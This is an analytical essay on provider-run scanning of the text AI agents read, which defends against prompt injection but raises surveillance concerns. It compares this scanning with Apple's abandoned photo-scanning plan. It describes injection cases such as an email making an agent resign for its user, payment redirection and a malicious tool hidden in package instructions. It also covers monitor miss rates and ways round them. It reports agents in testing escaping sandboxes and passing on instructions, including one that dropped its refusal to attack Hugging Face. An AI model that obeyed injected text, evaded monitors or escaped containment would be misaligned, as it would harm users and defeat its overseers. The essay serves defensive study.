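# Provider-run scanning of everything an AI agent reads: protection against prompt injection and the risk of surveillance

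## What an agent reads, and where it can be scanned

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as an email search, a web browser or a bank's payment service. It reads much text that its user did not write and may never have seen. An attacker can try to give the agent orders by putting them in that text, for example by sending an email or editing a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

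One defence against prompt injection is provider-side scanning. The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the agent's text on its servers. Before the agent acts on anything it reads, the provider passes the text through its own classifiers, which are models that judge whether it contains an attack. This protects users from strangers, but it also means that a company's software routinely examines their mail, files and web pages. Critics think this could become a surveillance system.

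### One task, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to find this month's electricity bill in the inbox and pay it. The model cannot open an inbox. It produces text, and one kind of text it can produce is a request that the program around it run a tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model has before it at that step. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. For the electricity bill, the cycle might run like this:

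1. The program sends the model the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns a call to the email search tool.
2. The program runs the search and appends the result: eight messages, with their senders, subject lines and opening sentences. Two are from the electricity company. The others are newsletters and advertisements that happen to mention electricity.
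3. The model returns a call to open the newer of the company's two messages. The program appends the full text of the message and of the attached bill.
4. The model returns a call to the payment tool, with the amount and account number it found in the bill.
5. The program makes the payment and appends the bank's confirmation. The model then writes a short message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

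By the end, the model's context contained one sentence from the user and some text from the developer. The rest was tool output, the text that tools return to the agent, and most of its authors were people the user had never dealt with. Tool output also accumulates, so the advertisements from step 2 were still in the context at step 4, when the model chose where to send the money.

Real tasks run much longer. A complex coding job can chain dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, and Bolin says a single turn of conversation could involve hundreds. The bill example resembles a banking task in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents under attack. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to have the agent send as much money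 as possible to the attacker's account.

### Why position is not enough

If a person paying the same bill saw an advertisement that said "transfer the money to this account instead", they would easily recognize that the instruction came from an advertiser, who has no authority to give it.

A language model gets all of its text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with how databases handle input. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data as a command. David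 C points out that a language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and processes instructions and data in the same way.

Providers do label the text. In Bolin's account, every item in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and providers train their models to give the higher roles more weight. This helps, but the model learns a tendency, whereas a database follows a hard rule. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls the ranking "a preference, not a partition". The tendency can also fail systematically. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds more than by its role label. So a sentence in the middle of an email, correctly labelled as tool output, can still influence the model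 as if the user had typed it.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text placed in something an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, wrote a harmless one in 2025. He suspected that AI tools were writing the messages he kept getting from recruiters on LinkedIn, so he added a line to his profile telling any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. Soon afterwards, according to The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works*, he received a recruiter's email containing one.

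The weakness was a few years old by then. By Rijo's account, the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September, a day after the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly posted an example. At that stage, attention was on people who typed the attack into the model themselves.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it, without ever touching the victim's system. They described attackers leaving the text on a web page, sending it by email, or tricking users into pasting it in themselves. They also classified the possible harms, which include data theft, fraud, malware, doctored summaries and making the assistant useless, and they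 showed working attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on applications they had built for the purpose. Scanning tool outputs is a defence against this indirect form, where the user has done nothing wrong and usually doesn't know the text is there.

### What a classifier does

A classifier scores a piece of text, commonly between 0 and 1, for one property, in this case whether it contains an injection. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen such classifiers on the kind of text that agents read, with 0.5 as the default threshold.

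Two rates describe how well a classifier does:

- The false-positive rate is the number of harmless items it flags, divided by the number of all harmless items.
- The detection rate is the number of injections it flags, divided by the number of all injections. What remains, up to 100%, is the share it misses.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the scanner flags, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. If injections are rare, most alarms may be false even when the false-positive rate is only 1%.

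Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more attacks. Liu's results for a detector called PIGuard show how severe this tradeoff can be. On a set of tool outputs, at the default threshold, PIGuard flagged 20% of the harmless ones and caught 73% of the injections. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. In one simulated banking task, it gave a score of 1.00 to the harmless tool output "Password updated."

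PIGuard did badly on this material, but other detectors did much better. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling what agents read, caught 82.2% of the same injections at the same 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting a classifier's threshold only trades missed injections against false positives, so improving that trade-off requires a better classifier.

### Where the scan can run

The scan can run on the user's own device. For example, Lasso Security publishes an open-source add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that checks each tool output against more than fifty patterns before the model receives it. Scanning on the device does not expose the text to anyone new, but the agent still sends the text to the model's provider unless the model also runs on the device.

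Companies can also scan at a gateway, a point on the network through which all their employees' traffic passes. Microsoft sells a service that examines prompts on their way to an AI model and, according to Microsoft, blocks attacks before they arrive. Because web traffic is encrypted, the gateway has to decrypt it, inspect it and encrypt it again. This requires the company to install a certificate on the devices it manages, according to Skaylink, a consultancy. The employer can then inspect the text under its own policies. The gateway's operator also has access to the text, and Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads* describes user and agent traffic running through Microsoft's own network service. Before the service left preview, its scanner handled text but not files, and it cut off anything beyond 10,000 characters, which a working agent's context can easily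 exceed.

That leaves the provider's servers, where Anthropic already scans tool outputs for Claude Code. Scanning there adds no new recipient, because the provider needs the text in readable form to run the model on it. Codex, for instance, resends the whole conversation with every request. The provider can receive text without keeping it, and Bolin explains that Codex resends everything partly to suit customers who have arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data. A scan does add a second reading of the text to reach a verdict on it, which the provider can store or act on.

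### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is to warn the agent. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the scanner leaves the suspect text in place and adds a note to the context with instructions to distrust it and return to the user's request. A false alarm does little harm, but the injection still reaches the model, which may follow it despite the warning.

The operator can instead drop the text before it reaches the model. This protects better against a real attack, but it makes false alarms more harmful. If the scanner drops a genuine electricity bill, the agent doesn't receive the amount due or the name of the payee.

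A stricter system stops the whole task. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested aborts the agent as soon as it flags any tool output, and Liu describes a variant that halts and asks a human. For the user, dropping a flagged output often has much the same effect as stopping the task. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags even one harmless output.

The last response is to record what the scanner flagged and perhaps to report the user. David C recommends that developers who build on language models log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's input and output, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Such a log would hold the user's correspondence along with the attack. Reporting goes further by passing the user's name to the provider's staff, an employer or the police. It makes little sense for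 injections, because the user is normally the victim and somebody else wrote the text. That would change if the same system began to score text for other things, such as evidence of a crime by the user.

### The comparison with encrypted messages

Much of the argument about scanning what agents read borrows from an older one about private messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the people communicating read their messages, so the service that carries the messages cannot read them or scan them on its servers. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) treats this confidentiality as the core requirement of private messaging. Client-side scanning checks messages or files on the user's own device instead, before encryption or after decryption. Proposals to use it against images of child sexual abuse set off a long fight between child-protection advocates and cryptographers.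 AI features can also weaken the confidentiality that encryption provides. Small models can run on a phone, but the paper notes that the more powerful ones need readable text on a company's servers.

### The dispute

There are three broad positions on scanning what agents read. Supporters hold that the provider should check everything, since the attacks are real and the provider already has the text. Opponents, citing the experience with encrypted messages, argue that a system able to inspect everything for one purpose will eventually be used for others, whatever its builders intended. A third group would instead limit what the agent can do, so that an injection that gets through achieves little. David C leans towards this third position and advises developers to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain a system's actions.

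The disagreement is about five questions. How often do scanners flag harmless text, and how much does that hinder users? Does scanning stop attackers who adapt to it? Will a scanner built to find injections continue to be used only for that? What can a government obtain from the provider, or require it to search for? Can users get the same protection without the provider learning, or keeping, what their agents read?

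## The case for scanning everything the agent reads

The main supporters of provider-side scanning are the providers, who argue first that users are badly placed to catch an injection. Microsoft (2025) points out in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that an attacker can write instructions in white text on a white background or in Unicode characters that do not print. The agent receives this hidden text along with the rest of the page, but the user cannot see it.

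Often the attacker doesn't need to hide the text, because the user isn't reading it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this on the company's own browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email telling the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email, treats it as an instruction and resigns on the user's behalf. The user could have prevented this only by reading the inbox first, which is the work they were trying to hand over.

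Blocking the agent from sending email would also prevent the attack, but it would make the agent much less useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an inbox assistant that may need to open unread messages from anyone, look through old ones and send replies. If a scanner could reliably remove the injections, the assistant could keep all three abilities.

### Approval prompts

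The older safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code long did this by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they read the plans and approved the commands without reading them, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

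Anthropic's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study and not told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the real one in a permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check that replaces these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the commands the testers approved, auto mode blocked 800 and allowed 110. It also allowed 6 that the testers had refused. The testers grew less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

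The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was studying its own product. A developer with a live customer database might check more carefully. Still, the gap is very large, and the programmer Simon Willison, who is otherwise cautious about Anthropic's results, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026, its executives also acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

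All this is good evidence for replacing the human reviewer with an automated one, but much weaker evidence for scanning what the agent reads. The check that outperformed the testers evaluates the agent's commands without receiving the emails or web pages that led to them, so supporters of scanning need a separate argument for reading that text.

### One classifier for every customer

Provider-run scanning can cover more than a mail filter because the provider receives the agent's whole context. A mail filter covers only mail, and even there it can be hard to know which mailboxes matter. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that Microsoft's assistant Copilot can read any shared mailbox its user can access, so it advises organisations to buy the licence that includes Microsoft's injection filter for every shared mailbox that receives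 outside email. A scan of everything the agent reads would cover messages from any mailbox.

Providers also argue that they can respond to new attacks faster than anyone else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says the company runs several AI monitors that identify and block injections, and that it can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack. Retraining the main model takes longer than updating a monitor.

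*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google produces such an update. The company collects attacks from its own testers, programs that generate attacks, outside researchers paid for their reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and enter it in a central catalogue. Software then generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some variants and tests them on others it held back. If an attack is urgent, engineers can meanwhile change a central setting, for example to block text that matches a certain pattern.

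The strongest version of this argument is that a provider sees attacks on all its customers, so an attempt on one can help protect the rest. OpenAI makes this claim most directly, saying that it looks for attacks across its "global footprint", imitates the techniques it finds and uses them to improve its defences. Its monitors can also catch attackers who test their injections on OpenAI's platform before using them elsewhere.

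A provider can update one classifier for all its customers without learning anything from their text. Google's account suggests that its system largely works this way, since none of the four sources that feed its catalogue is customers' mail. Microsoft likewise says that it improves Copilot through incidents that customers report and through synthetic prompts. The separate claim that watching everyone's traffic makes everyone safer depends mostly on OpenAI's word. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks it has found this way, and in November 2025 it said that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent.

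### Injections that spread

If an injection harms only the person whose agent reads it, that person could reasonably decline to have their text scanned. That would change if injections spread from one agent to the next, as the cryptographer Matthew Green expects. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, he predicts a worm, an attack that copies itself from victim to victim. Such a worm needs a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the text on. For instance, an email might tell an assistant to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, and each recipient's assistant would do the same.

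Green's evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their restricted environments. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other left instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what other agents did. One agent had decided that attacking the AI company Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but it reversed its decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green also reports that OpenAI has evidence of models passing on self-replicating injections, though he knew of no such attack in the wild.

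If a worm were circulating, anyone who turned scanning off would put other people at risk, much as an unvaccinated person can. This seems to be the best argument for scanning every agent, including those whose owners don't want it. For now the argument depends on a forecast, and Green himself doesn't conclude that every agent should be scanned. He doubts that the models that decide what to permit will prove reliable. Giving everyone the same classifier is also risky, because a worm that got past it once would get past it everywhere.

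### Spam filters and antivirus software

Providers compare injection scanning with filters people already use. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) presents its classifiers as an addition to Gmail's existing defences, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. OpenAI compares injections to the computer viruses of the early 2000s.

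Microsoft's email filter scans for prompt injection. Its Defender service classes an email that contains an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before it reaches the mailbox, where an assistant could read it. Microsoft turned this on by default for customers with the relevant licence and planned to finish the preview in early September 2026. Administrators can report false alarms and make exceptions, according to Microsoft's notice to customers.

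Supporters can argue that if a mail company's software may read every message to look for spam, it should also be acceptable to read the same message again to protect the agent. This argument is persuasive for email from strangers, but an agent's context also includes the user's own files and the output of commands on the user's computer, which spam filters don't examine.

The comparison with antivirus software doesn't support scanning by the provider either. Antivirus software usually runs on the user's machine and downloads updates, so a company can distribute its latest detection rules without collecting users' files. An injection classifier small enough to run on a laptop could work the same way.

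Green uses the comparison to argue against scanning, saying that defenders have been losing at spam filtering and antivirus for thirty years. That may be too gloomy, since email is still usable, largely because of filters. But a missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed injection may send money or private files to a stranger. A filter could therefore be good enough for spam but not for injections.

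### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of this kind of scanning. Anthropic introduced it as a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's API still had to turn it on. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

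Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the company's earlier engineering post describe the sequence:

1. The agent requests a tool call. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the employer has written, such as a ban on a particular command. It sets aside approvals so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, apart from some exceptions such as sensitive configuration files.
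3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, the action classifier. Its first pass produces a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before it decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and usually tries a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.
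5. If the action goes ahead, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans the result before the agent reads it. The probe covers file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. If the probe flags a text, it adds a warning to the context.

The probe in step 5 scans what the agent reads. When the agent opens a file in step 2, the probe scans the file's contents, even though the action classifier never checks them.

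Anthropic gives the action classifier much less: the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It removes tool outputs so that an injection can't directly influence the classifier, and it removes the agent's own explanations so that a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address for "validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still block the action because the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and the user asked for nothing of the kind.

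If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that can't see tool outputs can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic gave the classifier the tool outputs and the agent's explanations as well, it did worse at catching agents that overstepped. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

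Anthropic also wants the probe because the agent itself still reads the tool outputs. An injection that takes over the agent might steer it towards an action that the classifier labels harmless.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the action classifier on three sets of actions. The false positives and misses here are actions, not texts.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
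|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the false alarms, leaving about 40 in 10,000, but it also allows some actions that the first pass had rightly stopped. The 17% is about nine out of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

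Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

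Neither the engineering post nor the August announcement gives error rates for the probe. The announcement does report that in a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but that result covers the model, the probe and the action classifier together. The only figures Anthropic publishes for a single component are for the action classifier, which doesn't scan what the agent reads.

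Anthropic would reply that an attack has to get past the probe and then also make the agent do something that the action classifier accepts. Suppose the probe missed 20% of injections, a number invented for illustration, and the agent always heeded the probe's warnings about the rest. If the classifier then missed 5.7% of the resulting actions, the two together would let through 0.20 × 0.057, or about 1.1%, of injections.

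That multiplication assumes the two layers fail independently, and an attacker will look for cases where they fail together. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) suggests a case in which a software package's instructions include a step to fetch some model files with a certain tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The instruction reads like ordinary documentation, so a probe has little to flag, and running the tool looks like part of the job the user requested. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this.

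### What the other providers scan

The companies differ in how much they disclose about these defences. The table summarises their main descriptions, with Axios as the source for Meta's Muse.

| Product | What the company checks | Response | Storage | Can users refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Tool outputs, and separately actions | Warning to the agent; risky actions blocked | Not stated for the probe | Users can leave auto mode; administrators can disable it |
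| Gemini (Google) | Emails and files that a request draws on | Suspect items left out, or the whole answer blocked | Not stated | No opt-out mentioned |
| ChatGPT and other products (OpenAI) | Not specified | Injection blocked | Not stated | No opt-out mentioned |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft) | Content at "multiple layers" | Injection blocked | Prompts and answers can be retained; nothing on the scan's verdicts | No opt-out mentioned |
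| Muse (Axios) | Actions and connections | Allowed, blocked or sent to the user | Meta can use queries unless the user opts out | Users set what the agent may access |

Google's design is stricter than Anthropic's, because the suspect text never contributes to the answer. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one contains an injection, Gemini summarises the others. According to Google's guidance for administrators, Gemini also tells the user that it excluded some content for security reasons, and users can send feedback if they think it made a mistake. Without this notice, a false alarm would produce an incomplete summary that looked complete. The consumer app gives similar warnings, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*.

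Microsoft also sells a classifier called Prompt Shields to companies that build their own AI applications. The company has to decide how its application responds when the classifier flags something. The alert can go to the company's security team, so the employer may learn of the flag as well as the provider.

Meta's public account of Muse is mostly about controlling the agent's actions. A component called Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet and to connected services, and users can limit a permission to a single task, transaction or period. Green adds that classifiers first assess whether an action is safe, and then Sentinel applies fixed rules. Meta also has text scanners, which it publishes as LlamaFirewall, an open-source package described in *Cybersecurity for Agents*, so developers can use them without sending the text to Meta.

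These companies think a scan that stops some attacks is worth having on top of other protections, but none of them claims that scanning is enough. Microsoft says that its approach does not depend on blocking every injection, and that it prefers defences with hard guarantees where it can get them. Anthropic says that classifiers and probes affect what an agent tends to do but cannot limit what it is capable of doing.

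The companies also present scanning as their own security measure. None of the descriptions compared here cites a law or technical standard that requires it, or proposes making it compulsory for all providers. Scanning is spreading through default settings. Microsoft turns on its email filter for eligible customers without asking them, and new Claude Code users on a Pro plan start in auto mode.

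## The case against, from the dispute over encrypted messages

Critics of provider-side scanning take most of their arguments from the dispute over Apple's plan to scan customers' photographs. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check pictures against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Other large companies had run similar checks on their own servers for years, but Apple wanted to do part of the work on the customer's phone. Cryptographers objected within days.

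### Apple's plan

Software recognises known images by fingerprints computed with a perceptual hash function. The fingerprint stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes the picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bugs in our Pockets* that fingerprints also let a company search for the images without possessing them, since possession would be a crime in many countries.

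Apple called its function NeuralHash. According to the technical documents it published that August, the system would have worked like this:

1. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such images, would supply fingerprints. So would at least one similar organisation under a different government. Apple would use only fingerprints that appeared on both lists, and would ship them to every phone in encrypted form.
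2. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its fingerprint and compare it with the encrypted list. The cryptography hid the result even from the phone.
3. The phone would upload an encrypted "safety voucher" with the photo. The voucher held the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the picture.
4. Each voucher for a matching photo would give Apple one fragment of a key. With fewer than 30 fragments Apple could open nothing. With 30 it could open the vouchers of the matching photos, but no others.
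5. Apple would run a second, independent fingerprint function on the opened copies, to weed out pictures that someone had doctored to match. An employee would look at the rest. If they were abuse images, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple said it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. That estimate depended mostly on the threshold of 30 matches. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million harmless photos, but the company assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, an account with a million harmless photos would contain one false match on average. Apple would have a 63% chance of flagging that account if it acted on a single match, but a chance of less than one in 10^32 if it waited for 30.

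This arithmetic depends on false matches being independent of one another. They aren't independent when thirty pictures are near-identical shots of the same scene, or when an attacker has built all thirty to match.

The second possibility was soon demonstrated. Two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and showed others how to run it. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel Labs, had produced a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog. Brad Dwyer, of the computer-vision company Roboflow, then searched ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.4 million pictures, and found two pairs of different pictures that shared a fingerprint without having been altered to match, a nail with a ski and an axe with a worm.

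The accidental collisions Dwyer found did little to weaken Apple's claims. A collection that size contains about a trillion pairs, so two collisions are roughly what those claims would predict. The deliberate collisions were more damaging, though Apple had some answers. It said the extracted code was not the final version, and an attacker would still have to plant thirty doctored images on the victim's phone, fool a second function that ran only on Apple's servers, and then fool a human reviewer. Framing somebody this way would have been hard, though flooding Apple's reviewers with junk images would have been easier.

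Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It explained why in 2023, when Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, replied to a campaign group that wanted the scanning back. He wrote that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Critics had raised the first objection in 2021, and Apple had dismissed it then by promising to refuse any government that asked it to search for something else.

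### Failure, evasion and abuse

Abelson and colleagues published the fullest version of that argument in October 2021. The fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent public-key cryptography. They argue that client-side scanning in general can fail, that offenders can evade it, and that people with access to it can abuse it. They think that Apple did its best, with some of the top people in the field, and still did not produce a secure, trustworthy and effective design.

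Scanning can fail because every known method flags some harmless material. Fingerprint matching finds only close copies of pictures already on its list. Machine-learning models can also find new pictures of the kind they were trained on, and they are usually the best way to filter text, but their classifications are uncertain. A scanner that covers everyone wrongly flags material from a very large number of innocent people.

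A scanner is easier to evade when it runs on the user's device. To beat a scanner on a company's server, an attacker must guess how it works or test it where the company can see. With a scanner on their own phone, the attacker can keep altering a picture in private until it passes. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues did this to NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022), changing images' fingerprints with alterations that a viewer would barely notice.

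I would not put much weight on evasion as a reason to reject scanning altogether, because many offenders don't bother.

Companies sent NCMEC about 29 million reports in 2021, nearly all from services whose users could have encrypted the files first. Facebook found that more than 90% of the content it reported in two months of 2020 was identical or very similar to content it had reported before. Scanners seem to catch many careless people who share the same images, but far fewer careful people who make new ones.

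Abelson and colleagues worry more about misuse. Most phones have security holes, so they fear that hostile states, criminals or users' intimate partners might break into one and use its scanner for their own purposes. They also expect pressure from legitimate authorities: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Whether that has happened elsewhere is an empirical question, but they argue that only a policy decision limits the scanner to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text or speech.

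### A list that nobody can read

A fingerprint is a string of digits, and nobody can tell by looking at it which picture it came from. If an official persuaded the organisation that keeps the list to add the fingerprint of a photograph from a banned demonstration, the phone's owner would have no way to notice. Apple could not have checked the list against the original images either, because it did not hold them.

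Apple had two safeguards against this. Each fingerprint had to come from organisations under two governments, so no government could add a picture alone. Apple also planned to publish a short code computed from the encrypted list, so that users could confirm that their phone carried the same list as everyone else's. The code would have exposed a special list made for one dissident, but it would not have shown what was on the common list. Apple's reviewers would have been the last check.

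A machine-learning scanner, such as a classifier for prompt injections, doesn't even have a list. What it flags depends on its training examples, and the operator can change that by retraining it.

### Searching without suspicion

The remaining objection applies even to a scanner that never makes a mistake. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching their belongings, but client-side scanning searches everyone to find suspects. Abelson and colleagues note that its supporters could have asked to install it secretly on suspects' devices, or by court order on former offenders' devices, but instead asked for it to be on every device. The researchers call this bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed", and conclude that countries that prohibit bulk interception must also prohibit client-side scanning.

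They also think scanning on the phone goes further than a wiretap, because it can search notes and photographs that never leave the device, while a wiretap captures only what people send. For the same reason, they draw the line around spaces meant to be private, rather than strictly between the phone and the server. An encrypted backup in the cloud could therefore count as part of the user's own device, and a public blog would not, even if it ran on a computer at home.

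A defender of scanning can reply that a machine that only compares fingerprints and reports matches hasn't searched anyone in a meaningful sense. American law offers some support for this view. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that police may walk a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car without any suspicion of drugs, because the sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess.

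The reply works only if the scanner's target stays fixed and its false alarms stay rare. Unlike a drug dog, a scanner can be changed overnight, by remote update, to look for something else, such as pamphlets. So the disagreement about principle depends partly on the practical one about the list, and people who trust the list tend to find bulk scanning much less alarming.

### The case for scanning private messages

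Child-protection groups and many governments base their argument on the harm to victims. A child whose abuse was filmed may know for the rest of their life that strangers are still sharing the film. Matching finds copies of such films, but a messaging service that adopts end-to-end encryption without scanning on the device can no longer look for them.

The most careful defence from inside government is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson. Levy was then technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson held a similar post for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the centre's parent intelligence agency. They wrote as individuals and did not set out government policy. They complained that both sides treated "child abuse" as one problem. They distinguished several problems, including teenagers sharing pictures of themselves, adults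 grooming children, and offenders trading images with each other, and asked which techniques might help with each.

Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations, though they wanted more research. To protect the list, they proposed that several independent child-protection organisations in different countries agree on its contents, with cryptography to show that nobody had added anything else. To counter grooming, they discussed language models that run entirely on the child's device and could prompt the child to seek help. Such a scanner need not report anyone to the authorities, which removes much of what opponents of scanning fear.

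Their proposal for the list addresses the worry about secret changes, but it is less effective against open ones. If a parliament passes a law that requires companies to search for a second kind of material, the companies will have to build a second list, and good cryptography will only confirm that it is the list the law requires.

Ross Anderson welcomed the paper for widening the debate but rejected its direction. In *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), Anderson, who had co-written *Bugs in our Pockets*, doubted that software could recognise grooming in text well enough. He also argued that police officers, social workers and teachers who know the families do more for children at risk than scanners can.

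The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and maintains a list of their fingerprints, made the narrower claim in November 2025 that matching known images works, that companies already do it and that it protects users' privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary of the European negotiations by the anoni.net community. Someone who accepts this can support matching and still oppose software that reads messages for signs of grooming.

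Hundreds of scientists now dispute even the narrow claim. In an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), they write that all widely deployed perceptual hash functions are considerably less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed, citing recent research that includes work on Microsoft's PhotoDNA. They say that offenders can easily evade these functions and that attackers could use them to generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people, and they know of no viable alternative.

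The charity and the scientists are partly addressing different questions. The charity bases its claim on years of ordinary use, in which few people were trying to trick the software, while the scientists ask what happens when somebody tries. A false match also does less harm if a trained reviewer looks at the picture before anyone blocks the account. Apple planned to do this, but not every service has to. The scientists' case is easier to make for new images and grooming, since they see no sign that anyone can get error rates below a few percent.

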